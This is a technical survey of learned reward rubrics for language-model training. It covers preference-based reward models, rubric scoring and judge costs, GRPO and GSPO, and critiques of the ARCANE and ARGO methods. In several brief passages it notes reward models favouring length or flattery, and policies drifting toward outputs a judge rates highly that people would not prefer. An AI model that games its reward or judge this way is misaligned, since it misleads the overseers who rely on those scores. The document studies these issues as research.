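# Learning readable reward rubrics: legibility, faithfulness to preferences and cost

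## Reward models, rubrics and group-based training

A reward rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, for scoring a language model's output. The scores matter most in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives a number (the reward) for each one, and shifts towards the kind of answer that earned more. For arithmetic or programming, a few lines of code can compute the reward by comparing the answer with a known result or by running tests. Medical advice, essays and research reports have no such check, so developers have mostly relied on people's preferences between answers, and on a neural network trained to imitate those preferences. The network works up to a point, but nobody can read it to see why one answer scored higher than another. Researchers have therefore tried to learn a rubric instead, from the preferences themselves, from a network already fitted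 to them, or from examples by experts.

### From preference pairs to one number

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the answer that somebody preferred. A reward model is a neural network that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score, r. To fit it, developers typically use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

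The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the network gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual choice, which is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower this loss over all the pairs, which widens the gap between scores where the network ranked the answers correctly and narrows or reverses it where it didn't.

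No step in this procedure records or uses the reasons for a preference. The level of the scores is also arbitrary (adding 5 to both leaves the prediction at 73%), so a person can learn nothing from a score of 2.0 on its own. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives this opacity as its first argument for rubrics. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* traces part of the trouble to the data: one label has to cover accuracy, tone, completeness and everything else at once, and the network can learn to reward something that merely correlates with them, such as length or formatting. Detecting this takes experiments on the trained model, because the model contains no readable rule such as "longer is better". More data would help, but *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, points out that the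 theory behind these models assumes an infinite and consistent supply of it.

### One answer scored against a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write a rubric as a set of pairs, each a weight wⱼ and a criterion cⱼ that an answer either meets (1) or fails (0). The score is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

For example, a model might answer the prompt "Why does ice float?" with "Because it is less dense than liquid water." The weights below are those Gunjal and colleagues gave their four categories (essential, important, optional and pitfall), but the criteria are invented for illustration.

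| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | 1.0 | yes |
| Explains that water molecules form an open lattice on freezing | 0.7 | no |
| Gives an everyday example | 0.3 | no |
| Avoids the claim that trapped air makes ice float | 0.9 | yes |

The answer scores (1.0 + 0.9) / 2.9, or 0.66. Anyone who finds that too harsh can identify the rubric line that lowered the score and change it.

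However, the sum can give the same score to an answer that misses the one essential point. An answer that describes the lattice, mentions icebergs and avoids the trapped-air mistake, but never mentions density, also gets 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to weighted averages in general because strengths and failures on different criteria cancel out. Some systems therefore add a veto, so that an unsafe answer scores zero whatever its other merits.

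Real rubrics look much like the toy one. An example from the medical data of Gunjal and colleagues concerns a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis. Its two most heavily weighted items require the correct formula for the bicarbonate dose and a recommendation of about 150 mEq over the first four hours. The last item is a pitfall, "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", with a weight of −1, so an answer that meets it loses a point. For explicit scoring in training, however, the researchers replaced such numbers with category weights and gave pitfalls +0.9. They explained that pitfalls are worded positively ("avoids misinformation"), but this one isn't. Read literally under the +0.9 scheme, it would reward an answer for leaving out the risks. Rubrics are meant to make such errors easy to spot, and a person could find this one in a minute, but only by checking the rubric.

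### Explicit and implicit aggregation

The executor is the procedure that turns a rubric's criteria into a decision. Its main part is usually a judge, a language model that applies the rubric to an output. Gunjal and colleagues compared two versions. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and the results are then summed. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric, with its category labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1.

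With K outputs per prompt and M criteria, explicit aggregation needs K × M judge calls and implicit aggregation needs K. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt and averaged 7.5 criteria per rubric, so each prompt needs about 120 calls with explicit aggregation and 16 with implicit aggregation in every round of training. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports an average of 7,716 judge requests per training step on medical prompts and 6,908 on science prompts.

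The number of calls can fall between these two counts, because how the scores are added is a separate choice from how many criteria go into a request. The judge in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reads the whole rubric in one call and returns a score for each criterion, so K calls suffice and the addition remains visible. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes a compromise of up to four criteria per request; 16 outputs and eight criteria would then take 32 calls. Shen and colleagues increase the number of requests by comparing every pair of outputs under every criterion, which takes M × K(K − 1)/2 requests: 112 for eight outputs and four criteria, or 28 if one request returns all the verdicts for a pair. Training with separate requests took roughly four times as many requests and gave an average of 63.02 over four benchmarks, compared with 62.23 for combined requests.

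Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that judging one criterion at a time multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost far less. They prefer it as their main method to avoid the halo effect, long known from human raters, in which a good overall impression raises the score on every criterion.

The single rating, or implicit aggregation, worked slightly better as a training signal in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in a separate run, about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote a rubric for each prompt using a reference answer, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini acted as judge. Implicit aggregation brought a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics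 by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. (The abstract on the website of Scale AI, where they did the work, instead gives up to 28% on a subset of 1,000 HealthBench prompts.) It did only slightly better than a judge that compared each output with the reference answer. A generic list of criteria used for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

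GPT-4o-mini both assigned the rewards in training and graded the final HealthBench test, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because its questions have fixed correct options, and the gain there is much smaller.

A second set of experiments is more telling about what in a rubric does the work. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

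| Source of the reward | Score on the 1,000 test prompts |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

So a model that was given a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own, but without one, most of the advantage over plain comparison disappeared. The weights mattered surprisingly little, and choosing the right criteria seems to have mattered more than ranking them. In a further comparison, complete rubrics scored 37.2%, rubrics without category labels 38.8%, and rubrics with only the essential criteria 34.9%. The difference between the first two may well be noise, but it gives no evidence that the labels helped.

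### Legibility, faithfulness and cost

Legibility is how easily a person can read, check and edit the rubric. It depends as much on the executor as on the text. Under implicit aggregation, the judge weighs the criteria internally, so a person can read them but has no intermediate scores to inspect or weights to adjust. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* adds that the order of the criteria in the judge's prompt can sway the result. Researchers can measure legibility by counting criteria and words, or by comparing a rubric with one that people wrote to find missed, invented and redundant criteria. Since these methods examine only text, a more convincing test would be to give a person the rubric and see whether they can predict which of two answers it will favour. The survey found no agreed definition of rubric quality and no standard test for it.

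Faithfulness, the match between rankings made with the rubric and the preferences behind it, is easier to measure. Researchers hold back some preference pairs, score both answers in each pair with the rubric, and count how often the preferred answer scores higher. Random guessing would pick the preferred answer 50% of the time. They may also swap the order of the two answers to see whether the verdict changes, or test whether the rubric can pick the best of several candidates.

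The results depend heavily on how the pairs were made. Gunjal and colleagues built 3,027 pairs from HealthBench by taking answers that clinicians had approved and having o3 write a deliberately worse version of each. Judges of every size chose the better answer more often with a rubric than without, and the small judges gained most. However, a planted error is probably easier to catch than the difference between two answers that were both meant to be good, particularly when the judge has a list of the required facts.

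A bad rubric can also score well, since an incomplete list of criteria may still lead to the right choice. Agreement between judge models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. Rao and Callison-Burch measured both on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies with human ratings, using a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Four judge models averaged 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human labels. A rubric checked only against a second judge model could therefore look far more faithful to human preferences than it is.

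The cost of a rubric includes both learning it and applying it. Learning it requires preference data, computing time and perhaps experts' attention, while applying it requires judge calls, which use tokens, incur fees and add delays. In *Rubric-Grounded RL*, developers write the rubric once but call the judge at every training step, and these calls take up most of the elapsed time.

These aims conflict. An extra criterion may capture a preference that the others miss, but it makes the list longer to read and, under explicit aggregation, adds K calls per prompt. An ordinary reward model avoids both problems because it is fitted directly to the preferences and needs only one pass through a network, but it is not legible at all, since it has no text to check.

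### GRPO: rewards relative to a group

Training then uses the rewards to update a model, called the policy. The policy may be the model that answers prompts or one that researchers are training to write rubrics. The procedure is the same for both.

The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate how much reward to expect. That network is often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples a group of K outputs for the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group's own average as the expectation. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

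Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here is a group of four answers to the question about ice, scored with the rubric above. The mean reward is 0.664 and the standard deviation is 0.347.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density only | 0.655 | −0.009 | −0.02 |
| Density and lattice | 0.897 | +0.233 | +0.67 |
| Density, lattice and an example | 1.000 | +0.336 | +0.97 |
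| Blames trapped air, gives an example | 0.103 | −0.560 | −1.62 |

Training makes the second and third answers more likely and the fourth much less so. The first answer is perfectly correct and gets almost no push in either direction, because its neighbours happened to be better; in worse company it would have had a clearly positive advantage. (Implementations differ a little. Shen and colleagues divide by K − 1 inside the standard deviation, which shrinks all four advantages by about 13%.)

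If every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing to training. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering*, a 2026 paper on variance-aware rubric rewards, therefore gives as its first design principle that a useful reward must vary whenever the outputs differ in quality. Multiplying all the rewards by ten does not change the advantages, which causes problems for any penalty on length or judge time.

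The policy then changes in small steps. For each token (a word or piece of a word), GRPO computes a ratio w: the probability that the current policy gives to the token, divided by the probability under the older copy that produced the output. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as training makes several updates from one batch. Each token contributes

min(w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function holds w within a narrow range around 1. With ε = 0.2, a token in the "density and lattice" answer gains from a rising probability until w reaches 1.2; beyond that there is nothing more to earn. For the trapped-air answer, the incentive to lower a token's probability ends at 0.8. The clip thus stops a handful of samples from dragging the policy a long way in one go. GRPO averages these terms over the tokens of each output and then over the group.

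### GSPO: one ratio for the whole output

Every token in an output shares the same advantage under this scheme, yet each has its own ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, regard this as a mistake. Reweighting by a ratio of probabilities is a legitimate way to correct for samples from an outdated policy, but the correction works as an average over many samples, and GRPO has only one sample at each token position. What remains, they argue, is noise, which builds up over long outputs and can end in a collapse from which the model does not recover. The reward belongs to the whole output, so the ratio should too. Their method, GSPO, uses

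sᵢ = (π_new(yᵢ) / π_old(yᵢ))^(1/|yᵢ|)

where π(yᵢ) is the probability of the complete output and |yᵢ| its length in tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, as *HISPO* (2026) describes it. Without the exponent, a few tokens could swing the ratio wildly, and outputs of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

Suppose an output with a positive advantage has four tokens, with ratios of 1.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9. GRPO with ε = 0.2 clips the first and uses the other three. GSPO multiplies all four to get 1.08 and takes the fourth root, which gives s = 1.019. Zheng and colleagues set GSPO's range at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO, so GSPO would clip the entire output. The range has to be that narrow because averaging over length reduces the effect of each token's ratio on s. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, if one token has a ratio of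 1.5 and the rest have a ratio of 1, s is about 1.0004, right at the upper limit.

In the GSPO experiments, GSPO discarded about 100 times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, yet the model still learned more from the same computing budget. The model was a mixture-of-experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. After one update, about 10% of the sub-networks active for a given output had changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GSPO converged on this kind of model without the special workaround that GRPO needed.

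Their explanation is less well supported than their result. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on a closely related model that kept the clipping of whole outputs but removed the reweighting by s. The learning curves with and without the reweighting mostly overlapped. This suggests that the benefit comes from the clipping and that the argument about correcting for outdated samples may be irrelevant, though the test covered only one model and one mathematics dataset.

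### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round. Over hundreds of rounds it can still end up a long way from where it began, and the KL penalty guards against that. It measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model at the start of training, and subtracts the result, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the training objective. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the distance as

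q − log q − 1, with q = π_ref / π_new

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the reference model gives it 0.25, then q is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. With the β of 0.04 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, the penalty comes to about 0.008. PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps it outside, so that it doesn't get mixed up in the advantages.

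*AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration. This is easier to defend when the reward comes from checking against a known answer. When a judge scores outputs against a rubric, the policy may drift towards outputs that score well but that no person would prefer, and the KL penalty is one of the few things that limit this drift.

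## ARCANE: a model that asks questions and then writes a weighted rubric

In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, the best model-written rubrics came from reference answers, so someone had to know beforehand what a good answer looked like. A person who commissions a budget report or a floor plan may have only unwritten preferences and no such example. In December 2025, Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht presented ARCANE, a system in which a language model questions that person and then writes a rubric for the task. They designed it for agents, language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as spreadsheets and code. The rubric is meant to let the person check the agent's goal and change it without retraining.

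### The rubric as a reconstruction of hidden preferences

ARCANE has three roles. The stakeholder is the person whose preferences count, though in the experiments another language model plays this part. The manager is the rubric writer: it reads the task, exchanges messages with the stakeholder and produces the rubric. The worker then carries out the task with the rubric as guidance. DeepFlow Research's *Manager Agent Gym*, the platform that Masters and colleagues name as the repository for their code, has the same roles in larger teams, where the manager also assigns tasks and splits them up. (As of April 2026, its project page did not mention ARCANE.)

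Masters and colleagues write U*(y | x) for the utility of an output y on a task x, meaning how much the stakeholder values it. Nobody can observe U* directly, since a stakeholder can only answer questions, react to drafts or choose between outputs. The rubric approximates it with a weighted sum:

û(y | x) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(y)

Unlike in the example about ice, the score cⱼ(y) on a criterion can be anything from 0 to 1, so partial credit is possible.

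The approximation only has to preserve order, so û should be higher for A than for B whenever U* is. Suppose a stakeholder values three reports at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. A rubric that scores them 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10 is perfectly faithful in this sense, even though every score is wrong. Scores of 0.90, 0.39 and 0.40 match two of the values exactly but wrongly rank the third report above the second.

A rubric that ranks outputs correctly is enough for best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of the worker's N outputs. Masters and colleagues also suggest resampling outputs in proportion to their scores, where the relative sizes of the scores matter too. The first rubric above would then select the best report six times as often as the worst, although the stakeholder values the best report only about twice as much.

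A stakeholder who dislikes a criterion can delete it or change its weight before the worker starts. Masters and colleagues present this as one of the method's main attractions, and give the trade-off between correctness and conciseness as an example. Their three research questions are whether the rubrics are useful, whether they are faithful, and whether they are legible and easy to check. None of these covers what happens when somebody edits a rubric.

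### Training the manager in two stages

The manager is Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it trains on examples that each contain a task, a synthetic conversation with a stakeholder and a rubric written by an expert. The model learns to predict the conversation and the rubric token by token, which teaches it the format and the kind of criteria that experts tend to write.

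The second stage is reinforcement learning with GSPO. For each task:

1. The manager proposes a draft, the simulated stakeholder comments on it, and this repeats until the stakeholder is satisfied or the turns run out.
2. The manager writes four final rubrics (K = 4).
3. The worker produces one output under each rubric.
4. The training code scores each output with U* and subtracts small costs for the questions and for checking the rubric.
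5. GSPO makes the rubrics that led to above-average outputs more likely and the others less likely.

The reward in step 4 depends on the worker's output, not on whether the rubric would rank outputs correctly, so a criterion can raise the reward without helping to rank outputs. For example, the criterion "the workbook opens without errors" may prompt the worker to test the file, which improves the output and raises the manager's reward. But once every output meets the criterion, it no longer helps anyone choose between them. The reward is also noisy, because the worker's outputs vary from run to run and each rubric gets only one attempt. GSPO therefore treats chance variation in the output as an effect of the rubric.

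Masters and colleagues set the clipping range at 0.2 on either side of 1, which is common for GRPO but hundreds of times wider than the range Zheng and colleagues chose for GSPO. Because GSPO averages the ratio over the length of the output, a 200-token rubric would have to become about seven quadrillion times as likely before the upper clip took effect. The KL penalty and the low learning rate probably did far more than the clip to keep the manager close to its starting point.

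After each epoch (a pass through all the tasks), the training code replays the episodes with the lowest average returns to give the manager more practice where it did badly. This makes sense if poor rubrics caused the low returns, but the replay is wasted if the task was too hard for the worker, because a better rubric would not help much.

The second stage was small. Two epochs over 175 tasks with four rubrics each give 1,400 outputs, and training took 26 hours on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Masters and colleagues give the number of outputs per update as 128 in one place and 32 in another, which means roughly 11 or 44 updates before any replay. There were also fees for the worker, OpenAI's GPT-5, and for the judge. At one call per judged criterion, scoring the 1,400 outputs would take around 12,000 judge calls.

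### GDPval tasks and expert rubrics

The tasks come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work. It collected assignments from experts in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience, and published 220 of them. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Masters and colleagues removed tasks with file types that their system could not handle. They used 175 of the remaining 219 for training and 44 for testing.

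Expert annotators then wrote a "gold" rubric for each task, with 9 to 12 criteria in three stages. The gate stage covers basic compliance, verification covers correctness, and quality covers things like clarity and polish. Here is the rubric for a financial report in healthcare, slightly reworded:

| Stage | Criterion | Points | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Valid Word document | 10 | code |
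| Gate | Has the required sections | 10 | code |
| Gate | Includes a chart or table | 5 | code |
| Verification | Revenue totals match the source | 20 | code |
| Verification | Figures agree with one another | 15 | judge and code |
| Verification | Names the three largest revenue and expense categories | 15 | judge |
| Quality | Professional tone | 10 | judge |
| Quality | Recommendations that someone could act on | 10 | judge |
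| Quality | Polished formatting | 5 | judge |

The tasks have 2,601 criteria in total. A judge model checks about three quarters of them, and code, which is cheaper and more consistent, checks the rest. Two annotators worked on 20 of the tasks and agreed well on which criteria to include (kappa 0.82). Their weights differed by 3.2 points on average.

In the experiments, U* is the score on the gold rubric. Faithfulness to U* therefore means agreement with an expert's marking scheme as applied by a judge model, which differs from agreement with a person's choices. GDPval tested agreement with people's choices more directly. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare finished products without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took more than an hour, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. Masters and colleagues did not check whether products that score higher on their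 gold rubrics are also the ones people prefer. Their gold rubrics can now also be compared with other rubrics, because a GDPval record in the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for testing language models, includes a separate rubric scored in points.

GDPval is also an odd choice for a system whose distinctive feature is asking questions. Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context of each task into the prompt, and they list this as a limitation because working out what someone wants is a large part of real work. When they shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to infer the missing context. Those shortened prompts would have given ARCANE's manager much more to ask about.

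### Outputs with and without a learned rubric

Masters and colleagues compared four conditions on the 44 test tasks. In the condition without a rubric, the worker sees only the task and the manager picks its favourite output. In the SFT and GSPO conditions, the manager talks to the stakeholder and writes a rubric, which is used to guide the worker and then to rank the outputs. In the last condition, the gold rubric is used for both purposes. The numbers are average utilities with one and eight outputs per task.

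| Condition | N = 1 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Rubric from the SFT manager | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Rubric from the GSPO manager | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Gold rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The first column shows how much the rubric helps as a set of instructions, because with one output there is no selection. The learned rubrics add only 0.01 and 0.04, while the gold rubric adds 0.12, which still brings GPT-5 to only 0.70. Most of the learned rubrics' benefit appears at N = 8, where GSPO closes about 70% of the gap between no rubric and the gold rubric.

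If the rubric chose the best of the eight outputs, this is good evidence that it can distinguish better outputs from worse ones. But Masters and colleagues describe the measurement in two ways. In the main text, the rubric ranks the outputs. In the appendix, the main measure is the highest true utility among the outputs, which does not depend on the rubric's choice. The score without a rubric stayed at 0.58, which fits the first description, because the maximum should rise with more outputs if they vary. However, the GSPO condition gained slightly more from the extra outputs (0.12) than the gold rubric did (0.11), even though the gold rubric by definition picks the best output every time. The GSPO outputs may have varied more, or the figures may be maxima.

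Another problem with the no-rubric comparison is that it also removes the conversation. In the pseudocode, the stakeholder's feedback comes from U*, so the conversation can reveal information about the marking scheme. A worker given the transcript but no rubric might have done nearly as well. Masters and colleagues also didn't test the GSPO manager without a conversation, which would have shown how much the questions contribute.

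The paper compares SFT and GSPO at N = 8 with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the tasks by the size of the difference between the two methods and sums the ranks of each method's wins. GSPO won 22 tasks, lost 19 and tied three, with rank sums of 592 and 269 (p = 0.018). A fair coin would come up heads at least 22 times in 41 tosses about 38% of the time, so the number of wins alone isn't significant. The result is significant because GSPO's wins were generally larger than its losses, with an average rank of 27 compared with 14. So reinforcement learning seems to have helped a lot on some tasks and done mild harm on nearly as many others.

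The size of the effect is less clear. ARCANE reports averages of 0.6817 and 0.7460, which differ by 0.064, but it gives the mean improvement per task as 0.044. These two differences should be equal. The training also used only one random seed. The test accounts for variation between tasks but not between training runs, and a second run might have produced a noticeably better or worse manager.

Some details of the set-up also conflict. Masters and colleagues say they chose judges from different model families than the workers, to avoid bias towards models from the judge's own family, yet they list GPT-5 as the worker and GPT-4.1 as the judge, both from OpenAI. Their list of limitations names Qwen3 as the worker in the no-rubric condition. This is probably a slip, since they say elsewhere that all conditions used the same worker, but the comparison would be worthless if it were true.

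### Ranking quality and NDCG

To measure faithfulness, Masters and colleagues used normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from research on search engines. It gives credit for placing valuable items near the top of a list. For eight outputs, the formula is

NDCG@8 = [Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ rel*ᵢ / log₂(i + 1)]

where relᵢ is the true utility of the output that the rubric puts in position i, and rel*ᵢ is the utility of the output that belongs there in the ideal order. The logarithm makes lower positions count for less. A perfect ranking scores 1.

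Suppose the eight outputs have utilities from 0.90 down to 0.55 in steps of 0.05, and a hopeless rubric ranks them exactly backwards.

| Position | Divide by | Ideal order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 3.17 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

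The discounted utilities add up to 3.04 in the ideal order and 2.70 in the reversed order, so the worst possible ranking has an NDCG of 0.89. A random order would average 0.94. If the utilities were twice as far apart, from 0.90 down to 0.20, the reversed order would score 0.73 and a random one would average 0.87.

Here are the averages for ARCANE on the 44 test tasks:

| Rubric | Mean NDCG@8 | Standard deviation |
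|---|---|---|
| Untrained manager, no conversation | 0.800 | 0.081 |
| SFT manager | 0.810 | 0.088 |
| GSPO manager | 0.872 | 0.099 |

The NDCG of 0.87 may be no better than chance. Single outputs in the GSPO condition had an average utility of 0.62. If the eight outputs for a task average 0.62 and utilities run from 0 to 1, a random order has an expected NDCG of at least 0.84, and it is that low only if about five outputs have a utility of 1 and the other three have 0. Large differences in average utility between tasks could lower the overall figure further, but not below 0.78. Masters and colleagues report neither the spread of the utilities nor the score of a random order, and either would help to show whether 0.87 is better than chance.

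*A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves a stronger version of this. With the logarithmic discount, NDCG approaches 1 for every ranking function, good or bad, as the list gets longer. NDCG can still be used to consistently identify the better of two ranking functions, so the difference between their scores may be informative even when the scores themselves aren't.

That defence works when both functions rank the same items, but in ARCANE each system ranked eight outputs that its own rubric had guided. If the GSPO outputs were better on average, or closer together in quality, their NDCG would rise even with no improvement in ranking. The rise in NDCG from 0.81 to 0.87 is about three times its standard error, so the choice of test tasks probably doesn't explain it, but the different outputs might. Precision among the top three outputs improved by 8.3%, but the average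 number of swaps needed to correct the order of the top candidates fell only from 2.20 to 2.13. A fairer test would use all three rubrics to rank the same set of outputs.

The earlier increase, from 0.800 to 0.810, is well within the noise. It reflects both fine-tuning on expert rubrics and adding a conversation, so neither shows a measurable effect on ranking until reinforcement learning begins.

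The gains also varied by domain. NDCG rose by 12.5% on legal and compliance tasks (to 0.848) and by 11.5% on content and communication (to 0.905). It rose by only 1.9% on data analysis (to 0.822) and fell by 8.1% on operational tasks (to 0.830). Masters and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning helps most where quality has many aspects that are hard to specify in advance, such as tone or completeness. This is plausible, but the groups are small. If these four domains cover all 44 test tasks, at least 19 must be content tasks for the overall average to reach 0.87, leaving at most 25 for the other three domains.

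### Legibility by count and inspection

The learned rubrics are similar in length to the experts', as one would expect from a model that began by imitating them. A learned rubric has about 12 criteria of 17 or 18 tokens each, so a person could read it in a minute or two. GSPO made the criteria about one token shorter and put 14% more weight on quality.

One example concerns a floor plan for vendors at a public event. The gold criterion is "No table number should be assigned to more than one vendor across the layout." The GSPO manager's version is "Detects duplicate table assignments; each table ID unique across vendors." The two have the same meaning, and a stakeholder would have little trouble understanding either, although the gold criterion is arguably easier to read.

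Masters and colleagues claim that the shorter wording loses no specificity, but another pair from the same task is a counterexample. The expert asked for plans to deal with "no-shows, power issues, last-minute changes". The learned version mentions only "expected operational risks", which would count as an improvement if measured in tokens but leaves the judge to decide which risks those are.

For the same task, the three stages carry 5%, 53% and 42% of the weight in the gold rubric and 6%, 52% and 42% in the learned one. The manager closely matched the expert's weights, even though the expert had ignored the guidelines, which recommend 20–30% each for the gate and quality stages.

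Masters and colleagues conclude from counts and their own inspection that the rubrics are transparent and auditable. They did not test this by giving practitioners the rubrics and asking them to predict which output would win, find a faulty criterion or change the weights to suit a new preference.

### The calibration theorem

In an appendix, Masters and colleagues prove that a scorer can recover the stakeholder's ordering from several kinds of feedback, including ratings of single outputs, choices between two and choices from a list. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

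- Coverage: the outputs in training come from the same process as the outputs that the scorer will later rank.
- Realisability: some setting of the scorer's parameters reproduces the target exactly on those outputs.
- A strictly proper loss: the expected loss is lowest at the true target and nowhere else.

Suppose, for example, that the stakeholder is choosing between two outputs and prefers A to B with probability 0.73. Under the logarithmic loss, predicting 0.73 gives an expected loss of 0.58, while predicting 0.60 gives 0.62 and predicting 0.90 gives 0.70. Any prediction other than the true probability raises the expected loss. Realisability means that some scorer matches the true probabilities exactly, so a scorer with the lowest possible expected loss must match them too, except in cases that occur with probability zero. Since the probability of preferring A rises with A's utility advantage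 over B, the scorer ranks the outputs in the same order as U*.

The proof is sound but does not apply to the manager that Masters and colleagues trained, because they did not fit its rubrics with a strictly proper loss. In the second stage, they rewarded the manager for the utility of the worker's outputs, which they acknowledge in the same appendix is a separate procedure. They support this procedure only with a standard argument that the expected return should not fall by much as long as the policy moves in small steps. That argument could hold even if the manager's rubrics ranked outputs badly.

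Realisability is also a strong assumption for a weighted sum of a dozen written criteria. A stakeholder might value good formatting only when a report's figures are correct, and no fixed weight for formatting can express that. The theorem also assumes that the expected loss is minimised over the whole distribution of outputs, which 175 training tasks cannot guarantee. Coverage fails when somebody changes the worker, and Masters and colleagues warn that even a different number of samples or a different temperature can change the behaviour.

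### Spurious criteria and other limits

Masters and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their framework allows a manager to coordinate many workers, but they tested it with only one. The GDPval tasks take many steps, but each is a self-contained episode, so they don't test how ARCANE would handle a project that runs for weeks while preferences shift. They also did not compare ARCANE with generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict and would be the natural alternatives for use without retraining.

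The most serious concern in the ARCANE paper is that the manager could learn spurious criteria, which go along with high utility without contributing to it. The training includes no mechanism to prevent this. For instance, if good financial reports in the training data usually contain a chart, "includes a chart" may end up in rubrics for reports that don't need one. The paper suggests penalizing criteria whose link to utility does not hold across different conditions.

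ARCANE's design makes the problem worse, because the worker sees the rubric before it starts. A criterion that was only a sign of careful work, such as including a chart, then becomes an instruction, and even careless reports get a chart. The stakeholder can read the criterion and delete it, provided they realise that the charts didn't make the earlier reports good.

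## ARGO: turning an existing reward model into one readable rubric

ARCANE reconstructs what one stakeholder wants from one task. Chatbot developers usually start instead with a reward model already fitted to a very large number of preferences, and have no clear idea of what it rewards. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2026) presents a method for finding out, called Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO). It trains a rubric writer to produce rubrics that lead a judge to the same choices as the reward model. One rubric covers a whole domain, such as chat.

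Here, a rubric is faithful if it matches the reward model's scores, even where those scores differ from people's preferences. If the reward model gives flattery high scores, a faithful rubric should contain a readable criterion that rewards flattery.

### Matching the reward model's probabilities

For each pair of answers, the reward model's two scores give a probability that A is better, through the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge, a fixed reasoning model with the rubric in its prompt, supplies a second probability. ARGO looks for the rubric with the lowest average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. This is the quantity behind the KL penalty, put to a different use. If p is the reward model's probability and q is the judge's, one pair contributes

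p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose the reward model scores A 1.39 points above B, so that p is 0.80. Four rubrics might lead the judge to four different probabilities:

| Judge's probability for A | Divergence | Same choice as the reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.007 | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.092 | yes |
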